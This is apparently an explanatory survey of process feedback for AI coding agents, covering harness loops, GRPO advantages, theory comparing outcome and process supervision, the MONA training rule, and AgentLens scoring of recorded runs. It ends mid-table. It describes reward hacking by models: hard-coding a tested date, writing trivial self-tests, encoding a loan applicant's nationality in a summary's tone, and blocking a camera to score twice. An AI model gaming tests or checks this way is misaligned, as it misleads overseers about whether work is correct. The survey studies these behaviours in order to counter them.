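# Process feedback for AI coding agents: judging how the work is done as well as the final code

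## How a coding agent works and where feedback can enter

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It searches a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and finishes with a message to the user. People who build or use these agents can judge the final code, usually by running tests on it. They can also judge the process, including how the agent interpreted the problem, what it checked, and how it debugged. Comments and scores on the process are called process feedback. Tests are the main way to judge agents because they are objective and take little effort to run, but their results leave out nearly everything the agent did along the way. Research on process feedback examines how much this missing information matters.

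### The loop

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

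The loop that runs a coding agent needs very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a minimal agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark has five tools: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by submitting a patch (a set of line-by-line changes to the code). The model retains nothing between queries, so the harness resends the history of calls and results each time. Ark's standing instructions take 33 lines. Valente added one of them, a rule that the model must read every file before modifying it, after noticing that the model sometimes changed files it had never opened. This is about the simplest form of process feedback, in which a person watches how the agent works and writes an instruction to correct a bad habit.

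An agent's benchmark score always depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness alone can change the score a good deal. UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain reworked the harness but kept the same model. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The old harness had let the agent reread its own code, judge it satisfactory and stop. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run a check before declaring itself done.

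The full record of one attempt at a task, with its messages, tool calls and results, is a run. Papers often call it a trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent that books flights may end its run with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a coding agent the outcome is the state of the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) writes a run as

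$$\tau = (q, \mathcal{R}, \{(a_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{T}, y)$$

where $q$ is the request, $\mathcal{R}$ the repository at the start, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the action and the resulting observation at step $i$, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Someone who grades by outcome uses $y$ and discards the long middle term. The middle term is seldom hard to get. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

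### The stages of a software task

A coding agent working on a bug report usually goes through several stages, though rarely in strict sequence. *daVinci-Dev* gives the typical order as localize, read, edit, test and revise, with stages repeated or interleaved as the task requires. The list should also include the initial request, planning and the agent's final report.

An agent starts by reading the request and working out which behaviour the user wants and which existing behaviour has to stay. It has no information yet about which of perhaps thousands of files matter, so it searches for names from the bug report, opens likely files and follows the references between them. It then plans what to change and how to tell whether the change worked. Some harnesses make the plan explicit. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) shows the model its to-do list again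 before every turn. Planning also covers tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of research on agents that fix reported bugs, treats the reproduction test as a separate stage. This test deliberately triggers the reported bug, which gives executable evidence that the bug exists and guides the fix.

The agent alternates between editing and debugging. It changes a file, runs something, reads the error and changes the file again. If a new edit doesn't follow from evidence in the last result, the agent is guessing rather than debugging. Checking covers whether the patch resolves the issue and whether it breaks anything that used to work, a distinction the survey also makes. The agent finishes by reporting on its work. A confident report is weak evidence that the work is correct, and UT Austin tells students to inspect the changed lines and the test output before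 they accept it.

The stages are defined more by an action's purpose than by the tool used. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) sorts every action into exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning), based partly on what came before. Opening a test file, for example, can count as exploration before any edit and as verification after one. Mistakes also tend to surface at a later stage than the one where they were made, so *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* labels each failed run with the earliest stage that went wrong. If a test fails at the end because the agent was in the wrong file from the start, the label records the earlier stage.

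Two runs on the same task show how differently coding agents can work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two models in the same harness on a bug in Django, a Python web framework, where the correct fix is one line long. The runs took 37 and 36 actions. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times before submitting. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's test suite. The first run passed the tests and the second failed, but test results alone can't distinguish between two runs that both pass.

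### An invented example: the leap-day bug

Suppose a program has a parser that turns text into dates, and a user reports that it rejects "2024-02-29" as an impossible day. The bug is in a helper function that checks for leap years. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. The helper uses "and" where it needs "or", so it requires a year to be divisible by 400 but not by 100. No year meets both conditions, so the parser rejects every 29 February. The grade comes from one test, which checks that "2024-02-29" parses correctly.

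In run A, the agent first calls the parser on the reported date and reproduces the error. It traces the error to the wrong rule in the helper. It then writes tests to check that 2024 and 2000 have a 29 February and that 2023 and 1900 do not. It corrects the rule, runs the whole test suite and reports what was wrong.

In Run B, the agent starts by changing how the parser handles errors, and the test fails. It then loosens the limit on days per month, and the test fails in a different way. It undoes that change and adds a line that returns the right answer when the input is exactly 29 February 2024. The test passes, and the agent reports the bug as fixed.

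A test-based grade gives both runs 1. Yet the parser from run B will fail again on 29 February 2028.

Run B's code is wrong, and a better test would catch that. If the tests included a case for 2028, run B would score 0 without anyone having to read the run. An argument for process feedback that rests only on bad code is therefore partly an argument for better tests. But run B's working method is also poor, and no test of the final code can detect that. If the agent had found the right rule on its fortieth blind attempt, its code would be as good as run A's. Sahoo and colleagues scored a set of passing runs and classed 10.7% of them as "lucky passes" of this kind.

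### Kinds of feedback

Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the final result. Process supervision is feedback on how the agent reached the result, whether it concerns single steps or the whole run. Both terms come from work on mathematical reasoning, where Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

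Either kind can come from a person, a fixed rule or a trained judge, which researchers call a reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final result is correct. It is useful where no trustworthy test is available at the moment of judging. A process reward model scores the quality of the work, and here usage varies. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, the term means a judge that evaluates each step separately. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on agents that analyse data, also scores step by step and then takes a sum or an average to get a score for the run. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses the same name for a judge that reads only finished runs and computes

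$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, q_k$$

where $q_k$, between 0 and 1, is how well the run meets criterion $k$ of a written rubric and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The result is a process score. An invented rubric for the leap-day task might have four criteria of equal weight: the agent reproduces the failure before editing, finds the cause, tests more than the reported date, and runs the whole suite. Run A then scores 1 and run B scores 0.

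The example also shows how a rubric can penalize good work. A skilled programmer might see the misplaced "and" at once, correct it and run the test suite within a minute. The rubric would mark that run down for not reproducing the bug, although nothing was wrong with it. Anthropic warns against graders that require particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and advises that it is often better to grade the result than the steps. In the same guide, Anthropic still recommends grading the record of the run in addition to using tests, with a clear rubric for matters such as how the agent calls its tools. The two recommendations are compatible as long as the rubric allows more than one way of doing good work.

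A further distinction concerns what the feedback contains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, separate evaluative signals, which tell how good an action was, from directive ones, which tell what the agent should have done instead. A passing test evaluates and gives no direction. "You should have checked the file first" does both. Evaluative signals are more plentiful, since almost any reaction implies some verdict, while directive ones carry more information each. This distinction cuts across the one between process and outcome, as four possible comments on run B illustrate:

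| | Evaluative | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| On the outcome | "The test passes." | "29 February 2028 has to parse too." |
| On the process | "That was guesswork." | "Reproduce the error before you edit anything." |

### Three uses of process feedback

The comment in the bottom right cell could reach the agent while it is still working. In Claude Code, a user can stop the agent with a key press or type a correction that the model receives as soon as the current tool calls finish. Steering means giving the agent advice during a run without changing the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output). Its effect normally ends with the session, unless someone saves the advice as a standing instruction, as Valente did.

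Feedback can also come after the run, as a grade. Developers use grades to compare agents and to select among several attempts at the same task, keeping the one with the highest score. With only the one test, they would have to choose between runs A and B at random, but the process score would determine which to keep. Selection, too, leaves the model unchanged.

Feedback used in training changes the model's weights. Developers can train the model to imitate runs that scored well, train it on written corrections, or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

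Evidence about one of these uses transfers poorly to the others. When a judge picks the better of two finished runs, neither run was produced to score well with that judge. Once a model trains against the judge, it can learn to exploit any of the judge's flaws. If the rubric rewards writing tests, the model may learn to write many worthless ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Tests can be exploited in the same way, as in run B.

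### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It tries a task, a test or a judge assigns the attempt a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the choices in well-rewarded attempts become more likely and those in badly rewarded attempts less so. The algorithm needs a standard for what counts as well rewarded. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes that standard from the model's other attempts. The model tries the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. An older method, PPO, needed an additional learned estimate for this purpose. Each run in the group gets an advantage:

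$$A = \frac{R - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

$R$ is the reward of the run. Training makes the choices in that run more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to software agents, with a reward of 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The paper computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs, and adds a tiny constant to it so that the formula never divides by zero.

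Suppose that in a group of four attempts at the leap-day bug, runs A and B pass and the other two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so runs A and B each get an advantage of +1 and the failures each get −1. Training therefore strengthens the special-casing in run B as much as the diagnosis in run A. The same advantage also applies to every step of a run, so a pointless file search in run A gets as much credit as finding the faulty rule. The formula does not address credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a long run caused its success or failure.

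If the group holds only runs A and B, both rewards are 1 and equal the mean, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from either run. The same happens when every run fails. Such groups can be common. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found that they made up 69% of groups in one training run on school mathematics problems with four runs per group.

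A process score can separate runs that get the same test reward. Adding a tenth of it to the test reward gives run A 1.1 and run B 1.0. In the group of two, the mean is then 1.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Adding a twentieth would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up even a small difference when it is the only one in the group. In the group of four, if both failed runs have a process score of 0, the advantages are about 1.09 for run A, 0.90 for run B and −1.00 for each failure, close to the +1 and −1 that the test rewards alone would give. The process score therefore has the most influence when all runs in a group get the same test reward, and in that case the division amplifies a judge's error as much as a correct verdict.

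GRPO's formula accepts only numbers, so written feedback such as "Reproduce the error before you edit anything" has to be converted to a low score, which loses the instruction. Training on the text itself requires other methods.

The leap-day example, which was built to make run A look good, leaves three questions open. Why do process grades and outcome grades differ in real runs? When people watch an agent work, what do they give feedback on, and would a rubric like the one above include it? And which trains better agents, supervision of the outcome, of the process or of both? Recorded runs help mainly with the first question, and session logs, surveys and expert labels with the second. Answering the third requires experiments in which researchers train otherwise identical agents on different feedback.

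## Theory: what feedback on steps can add to a pass or fail

The usual theoretical case for process supervision is about credit assignment. A coding agent may take a hundred steps before the tests run, and the tests return only a pass or fail. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) points out that many different combinations of actions could have produced the same result, and that the problem gets worse as runs get longer.

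Averaging over many runs can show which steps help. Suppose an agent passes a task 60% of the time when it reads a certain file early and 40% of the time when it doesn't. About 50 runs of each kind are enough to distinguish that difference from chance. If reading the file changes the pass rate by only two percentage points, detecting the difference takes about 5,000 runs of each kind. A programmer who understands the task could recognize the step as useful after watching a single run.

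GRPO also gets no training signal from a group whose runs all pass or all fail. If each run passes independently with probability $p$, the probability of such a group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of runs in the group. With groups of eight, this is 43% for a task the agent passes 90% of the time and 66% for a task it passes 5% of the time.

All of these increase the number of runs needed, and a developer can often pay for more. Theory can show how fast that number grows as each run gets longer.

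### When outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under standard assumptions about the data, outcome supervision requires more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This is slower growth than most people had assumed. Their main setting is offline learning, in which the learner works from a fixed collection of recorded runs. With process supervision, every step $h$ in a run of $H$ steps has its own reward $r_h$. With outcome supervision, the learner gets only the total, $R = r_1 + \dots + r_H$.

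The method is simple. The learner takes half of the recorded runs and fits a model of the step rewards, choosing the one whose predicted totals come closest to the observed totals. It uses that model to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then train on the result. For any policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions, which for an agent means the model with its current weights), the error of the fitted model satisfies

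$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the total according to the fitted rewards. $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which has to be correct, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

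$C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures coverage, meaning how well the recorded runs represent what the new policy would do. For each pair of a situation and an action, we can divide how often the new policy reaches that pair by how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, reached it. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy relies on an action that the recorded agent almost never took, the ratio is huge and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

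Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single steps is enough for outcome supervision. Many researchers had thought it required the ratio for whole runs, which can be far larger. Suppose a run has a hundred steps with two options each, the recorded agent chose between them at random, and the new policy always picks the better one. At any single step the new policy takes the better option twice as often as the recorded agent, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2. But the recorded agent would make all hundred good choices only about once in $2^{100}$ runs, so the ratio for whole runs is about $10^{30}$.

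One worry about their method is that errors might cancel. The fitted model could overrate the first half of every recorded run by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3, and its totals would still be right. It might then give a badly wrong total for a new policy that combined beginnings and endings differently.

The proof deals with this by looking at states that many recorded runs pass through. It assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state depends only on that state and not on how the agent got there. The recorded runs therefore combine every sort of beginning with every sort of ending. If the model overrated some beginnings by 0.3 and rated others correctly, some of these combinations would have wrong totals, and the model would fit the data badly. A model that fits well must therefore have nearly the same error on all beginnings that lead to the state, and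 nearly the opposite error on all endings that follow it. The new policy's runs through that state have the same two errors, so they cancel there too. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ times as often as the recorded agent did. Applying this argument at each step of a run shows that the average squared error under the new policy is at most about $H^3 C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ times the average squared error on the recorded runs.

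### What a polynomial factor costs

A polynomial difference is much milder than an exponential one, but it could still be decisive for someone paying for runs of 100 steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study runs of $H$ steps with step rewards between 0 and 1. They show that outcome supervision needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs in the worst case to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for process supervision is smaller by a factor of $H$, at $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so a learner with only outcomes may need 100 times as many runs when each run has 100 steps. They prove the higher figure with a simple problem, a fixed chain of steps with two options at each. The learner has nothing to discover about how the environment works, so the difficulty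 comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one number. They get the same leading dependence on $H$ when the label only records which of two runs a person preferred.

These are worst cases, and a typical task may be much easier. But both theorems also assume that the result is a sum of step rewards, while passing a test is often closer to all or nothing. Ren and Xie consider the extreme version, in which a run succeeds only if every step is right. Even with excellent coverage ($C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ at most 2), the learner may need a number of runs that grows like $2^H$. From their bound, getting within one eighth of the best success rate takes more than 260,000 runs at 20 steps and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ at 100. The problem is like opening a lock with a hundred two-way switches, where the recorded runs set each switch at random. Practically every run fails, and the failures all look the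 same. If each switch were labeled right or wrong, one run would reveal the combination.

A coding agent usually faces a much easier problem than the lock. It can undo a bad edit, so a run can still succeed after a wrong step, and developers normally start from a model that already passes some of the time. The more steps a task has where a mistake can't be fixed, the more it resembles the lock.

The Markov property is a more awkward assumption for coding agents. If the state is the whole history that the harness resends at every step, two runs hardly ever share a state once they have diverged, so the proof lacks the shared states it relies on. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model appends each new token to its context, coverage by state and action essentially becomes coverage by whole run. Outcome and process supervision are still equivalent in that case, but only because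 the guarantee is now very weak for both. In practice, a model treats similar histories in similar ways, so two runs that have opened the same file and hit the same error are effectively in the same state. Ren and Xie mention looser definitions of coverage that depend on which functions the learner can represent. These would be the natural starting point for a version of the theorem that fits language models.

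The offline theorems take the data as given, but agents trained with GRPO generate their own runs as they learn. Chen and colleagues study this online case and give an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone. The number of runs it needs grows polynomially in $H$, provided that some single dataset could in principle cover everything the agent might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with outcomes alone is exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function. They warn that a learner that fits a reward model before using it to explore can get stuck where its own runs never reveal the model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and values together.

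The credit-assignment argument for process supervision is therefore weaker than it first looks, but it is not refuted. The length of a run, on its own, makes learning from outcomes harder but not impossible. How much harder depends on the data and on how the steps combine into a result.

### Scoring a step by its effect on success

If outcomes contain enough information to recover step rewards, a developer might produce step scores from outcomes and skip the human labelling. Jia and colleagues analyse the usual way of doing this. Take some fixed policy $\mu$, for example the agent as it is today. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be its probability of eventually passing the tests from state $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ its probability of passing if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

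$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Their second main result is that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward model. An agent that maximizes the sum of these advantages over a run also maximizes its chance of passing. GRPO's advantage, by contrast, compares a whole run with its group.

In a simplified version of the leap-day bug, with invented numbers and only two steps, today's agent starts with a 30% chance of passing. If it patches the parser first, its chance rises to 60%, and nothing it does afterwards changes that. If it starts by tracing the error to its source, its chance drops to 10% because it usually gets lost when it tries this, but the right second step would make success certain.

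| | First step | Second step | Sum of advantages | Sum of success probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the parser | 0.3 → 0.6 (+0.3) | 0.6 → 0.6 (0) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Trace the error | 0.3 → 0.1 (−0.2) | 0.1 → 1.0 (+0.9) | 0.7 | 1.1 |

When the advantages are summed, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving the final chance of success minus the starting 0.3. The starting value is the same for every route, so the ranking is correct. The last column adds up the success probabilities themselves, the values of $Q^\mu$, and puts the worse route first. This sum rewards the agent for reaching a promising position early and then again for staying there. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding $Q$ can go wrong in general, with an example where the resulting policy scores at least 1/3 below the best on a scale from 0 to 1. Several published methods for training language models nevertheless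 use estimates of $Q$ as step rewards.

Tracing the error is the right first step in this example, but it scores −0.2 because the advantage measures how well the current agent would continue from there, and it would continue badly. The theorem still holds because training adds up the scores over the whole run, and the +0.9 that follows outweighs the −0.2. Someone who read each score separately, like a reviewer's comment, would wrongly conclude that tracing the error was a mistake.

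Scoring the steps also takes a lot of computation. The standard method is to restart the agent from the state after each step, let it finish several times, and count how often it passes. Sixteen restarts per step give a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. A run of 100 steps would need 1,600 extra continuations, and the estimates would still be too noisy to detect a step that changes the chance of success by two points. The theorem's guarantee also weakens in proportion to the length of the run, because estimation errors accumulate over the steps.

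### The argument from oversight

In both theorems, the goal is the final result. The step rewards are shares of the total, and the advantage is a change in the probability of passing, so neither rewards good method for its own sake. Better credit assignment helps identify the steps that made the test pass, even if those steps were bad practice. In run B of the leap-day example, the agent ended by hard-coding the one date in the test. That edit may have raised its chance of passing from 0.2 to 1, which would earn it an advantage of +0.8, probably the highest in the run.

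A separate argument for process supervision starts from this weakness. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, contrasts systems optimized end to end for a final result with systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they trusted the plan and the parts, although nobody had watched a hundred earlier copies unfold in space. Programmers often trust an algorithm in the same way, because they have reasoned about what each function does.

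Stuhlmüller and Byun expect two benefits from process supervision. It works for tasks where results arrive too late or never, such as long-range forecasts. It also leaves less room for reward hacking, because an agent that only gets credit for steps that make sense to a supervisor has less reason to look for unintended ways to get a good result. But they write that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it has already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

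### MONA: approval without consequences

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a training rule and test it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They target what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an early step can weaken the check that a later step has to pass.

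Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. MONA cuts that link. At step $i$ it trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, a supervisor's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't enter at all. The agent can still carry out long plans, because the supervisor looks ahead when approving a step, but all the foresight that training adds comes from the supervisor. The supervisor must judge the action by how promising it looks and may not wait to see how things turn out.

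In one of the experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model gets a short programming problem in plain language and works in two steps. First it writes ten test cases, and another language model scores whether they are valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. Then it writes a solution, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the solution passes, minus a small penalty for long code. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement.) The model can exploit this setup by writing tests that are correct but trivial, and then code that does just enough to pass them.

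Farquhar and colleagues trained models ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the step of writing the tests, and MONA did not. With ordinary training, the models learned to write easy tests. They got a high measured reward, but their code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code did better on the held-back tests. Step scores alone did not prevent the hack, since the ordinary models also got a score for their tests and learned to exploit what that score left out.

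This is a two-step task built to contain a loophole, and it is very different from a hundred-step run in a real repository. The situation is still realistic enough, because coding agents routinely write their own tests. *MONA Three Month Later*, a follow-up from the same project, describes the task as a proxy for complex software development, where developers may have to rely on the agent itself to specify what counts as correct.

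MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In some cases the model wrote a function that listed the test inputs and returned the expected answer for each, which is run B's trick on a larger scale. The length penalty, not MONA, removed the incentive to do this.

MONA's ban on real consequences also conflicts with advantage-based step rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tried combining the two in another task, where a model summarizes a loan application and then decides on it from the summary, and should ignore the applicant's nationality. They computed approval for the summary by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the decision. This estimates $Q^\mu$, and subtracting $V^\mu$ to get an advantage would not change which summary scores best. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy detected it. "Process reward"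 therefore covers two kinds of score with opposite effects on safety. Scores derived from results help with credit assignment but bring back the incentive to game the results, while scores based on a supervisor's judgement remove much of that incentive but depend on the quality of the judgement.

### How much can a supervisor judge?

Critics object most strongly to that dependence on the supervisor. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, accepts that this kind of approval solves the narrow problem it is meant to solve, but expects it to severely limit what a capable agent can do. In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. The question might be brilliant, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the whole design can't tell it from a thousand equally plausible emails that lead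 nowhere, and the agent has no incentive of its own to choose the useful one. To judge properly, the supervisor would have to redo much of the project. The equivalent in software might be an agent that asks to log one obscure variable because of something it noticed sixty steps earlier. Byrnes also argues that the agent could not make moves that work for reasons no human yet understands. He cites move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. He adds that the agent will gradually learn to oversell its proposals.

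The MONA researchers partly agree. They accept that an agent trained their way will almost by definition score lower on the measured reward, and that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the models of the time, because developers could still catch and patch those models' reward hacking. But in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* and the discussion below that post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah dispute how severe the limit is. They argue that judging a proposal is often easier than coming up with it, that the supervisor sees the history of the run, and that the agent can explain its reasons. They would also let the supervisor see the immediate result of an action, which for a coding agent would include the output of the command it just ran. That would settle many cases like the obscure variable, where the value of a step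 is clear as soon as the log prints.

They also point out that performance on the held-back tests rose during MONA training, so the agent did learn something useful from approval. But the agent had instructions to program badly and the model that scored its tests did not, so the experiment can't show that an agent would overtake its supervisor, which is the situation Byrnes's objection is about. His objection has less force for present-day coding work, where an experienced programmer can usually follow what an agent is doing. He himself thinks current systems might lose no capability, or might even gain some.

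Developers can also choose a setting in between, where training counts rewards from the next few steps and relies on approval for anything later. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera's view can score twice. As they counted rewards from further ahead, the agent found this trick more often, but it also tended to perform better, especially when they added noise to the approval.

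Noisy approval is still derived from the right answer, but real supervisors would have to learn what to approve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in this grid world with classifiers trained to recognize intended and hacked behaviour. In the original results, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best run with learned approval showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. The run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failure to undertraining. An agent that seldom finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

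## Analysis of recorded runs: what a passing test leaves out

In the leap-day example, run B passed its test by trying things until one worked. To find out how often real agents do this, researchers collect thousands of finished runs and score how the agent worked in each. These studies require few resources because the runs already exist and no model has to be trained. Their weak point is the scoring, since someone has to define good work in terms that a program can measure.

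Sahoo and colleagues built AgentLens for this purpose and tried it on 2,614 runs by eight models. All the runs used the open-source harness OpenHands on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked GitHub issues that grades patches by running tests. AgentLens compares each run with other runs that solved the same task, so it only works on tasks with at least five passing runs. This requirement left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

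### Scoring a run against known solutions

AgentLens first uses fixed rules to label every action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration. Text searches always count as exploration and test runs as verification, but the label for reading a file depends on what the agent has already edited.

To check the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled the same 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.933. The fixed rules matched the consensus label 93.8% of the time. Most confusion between exploration and verification involved files the agent read after an edit, when it might be checking its change or still looking around.

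People can evidently apply these labels consistently, but the boundaries between them are still open to debate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, developed a similar scheme for a tool called Graphectory. Two of them and GPT-5 labelled the agents' commands independently, and the two humans then resolved the disagreements. Their rules classify running a test before any edit as part of locating the bug, while AgentLens classifies it as verification. The two tools would therefore label the agent's first step in run A, reproducing the error, differently.

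Next, AgentLens merges five passing runs of a task into a graph, always leaving out the run it is about to score. The runs share a path where they do equivalent things, such as reading overlapping parts of the same file, and branch where they diverge. Each route through the graph is one known way to solve the task, so a new run doesn't have to match a single reference solution.

AgentLens then scores the new run on four signals. Overlap measures whether the run takes the same steps as a known solution in roughly the same order. Coverage is the share of steps in the graph that appear anywhere in the run. Timing compares the mix of exploring, editing and checking in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the known solutions. Coherence depends only on the sequence of labels:

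$$\text{coherence} = \frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

$F$ is the number of moves forward, for example from exploration to implementation, $B$ is the number of moves back, $r$ is the number of blind retries, and $T$ is the number of transitions between actions. A run with six moves forward, two back and four blind retries among twelve transitions has a coherence of 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.5.

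With every signal on a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

$$f = 0.20\,\text{overlap} + 0.15\,\text{coverage} + 0.30\,\text{coherence} + 0.35\,\text{timing}$$

Sahoo and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278 other runs. In the main set, a random passing run outscores a random failing run about 77% of the time. With a simpler method, which compares the new run with each passing run and keeps the best match, the figure is about 80%, but this method can't show where the run left the known paths.

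The quality tiers come from a different formula:

$$q = 0.25\,\text{coverage} + 0.25\,\text{coherence} + 0.18\,\text{stages} + 0.12\,\text{sequence} + 0.10\,\text{overlap} + 0.10\,\text{outcome}$$

Coverage is measured against the best-matching route through the graph. The stages term is the share of the reference's kinds of work that the run matches at least once, and the sequence term measures how similar the order of the run's labels is to the reference's. The outcome term is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Passing runs are Ideal if they score 70 or more, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47.

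### How many passes were lucky

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. An automatic decision tree sorted the Lucky Passes into five types. Usage is measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Share | Mean actions | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: repeated attempts until one works | 34.4% | 36 | 857,000 |
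| Incomplete fix that the tests accept | 33.6% | 12 | 162,000 |
| Minimal edit with no verification | 15.6% | 3 | 34,000 |
| Valid solution unlike the known ones | 12.3% | 16 | 233,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 4.1% | 50 | 1,377,000 |

Among the examples of excessive exploration, a run by GPT-4.1 on a Django bug with a one-line fix used the most tokens, 2.6 million. The agent made the right edit at its sixth action and ran the relevant tests successfully at its 43rd. It then spent 57 more actions looking through directories.

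The models differ far more in their Lucky Passes than the overall figure of 10.7% suggests:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
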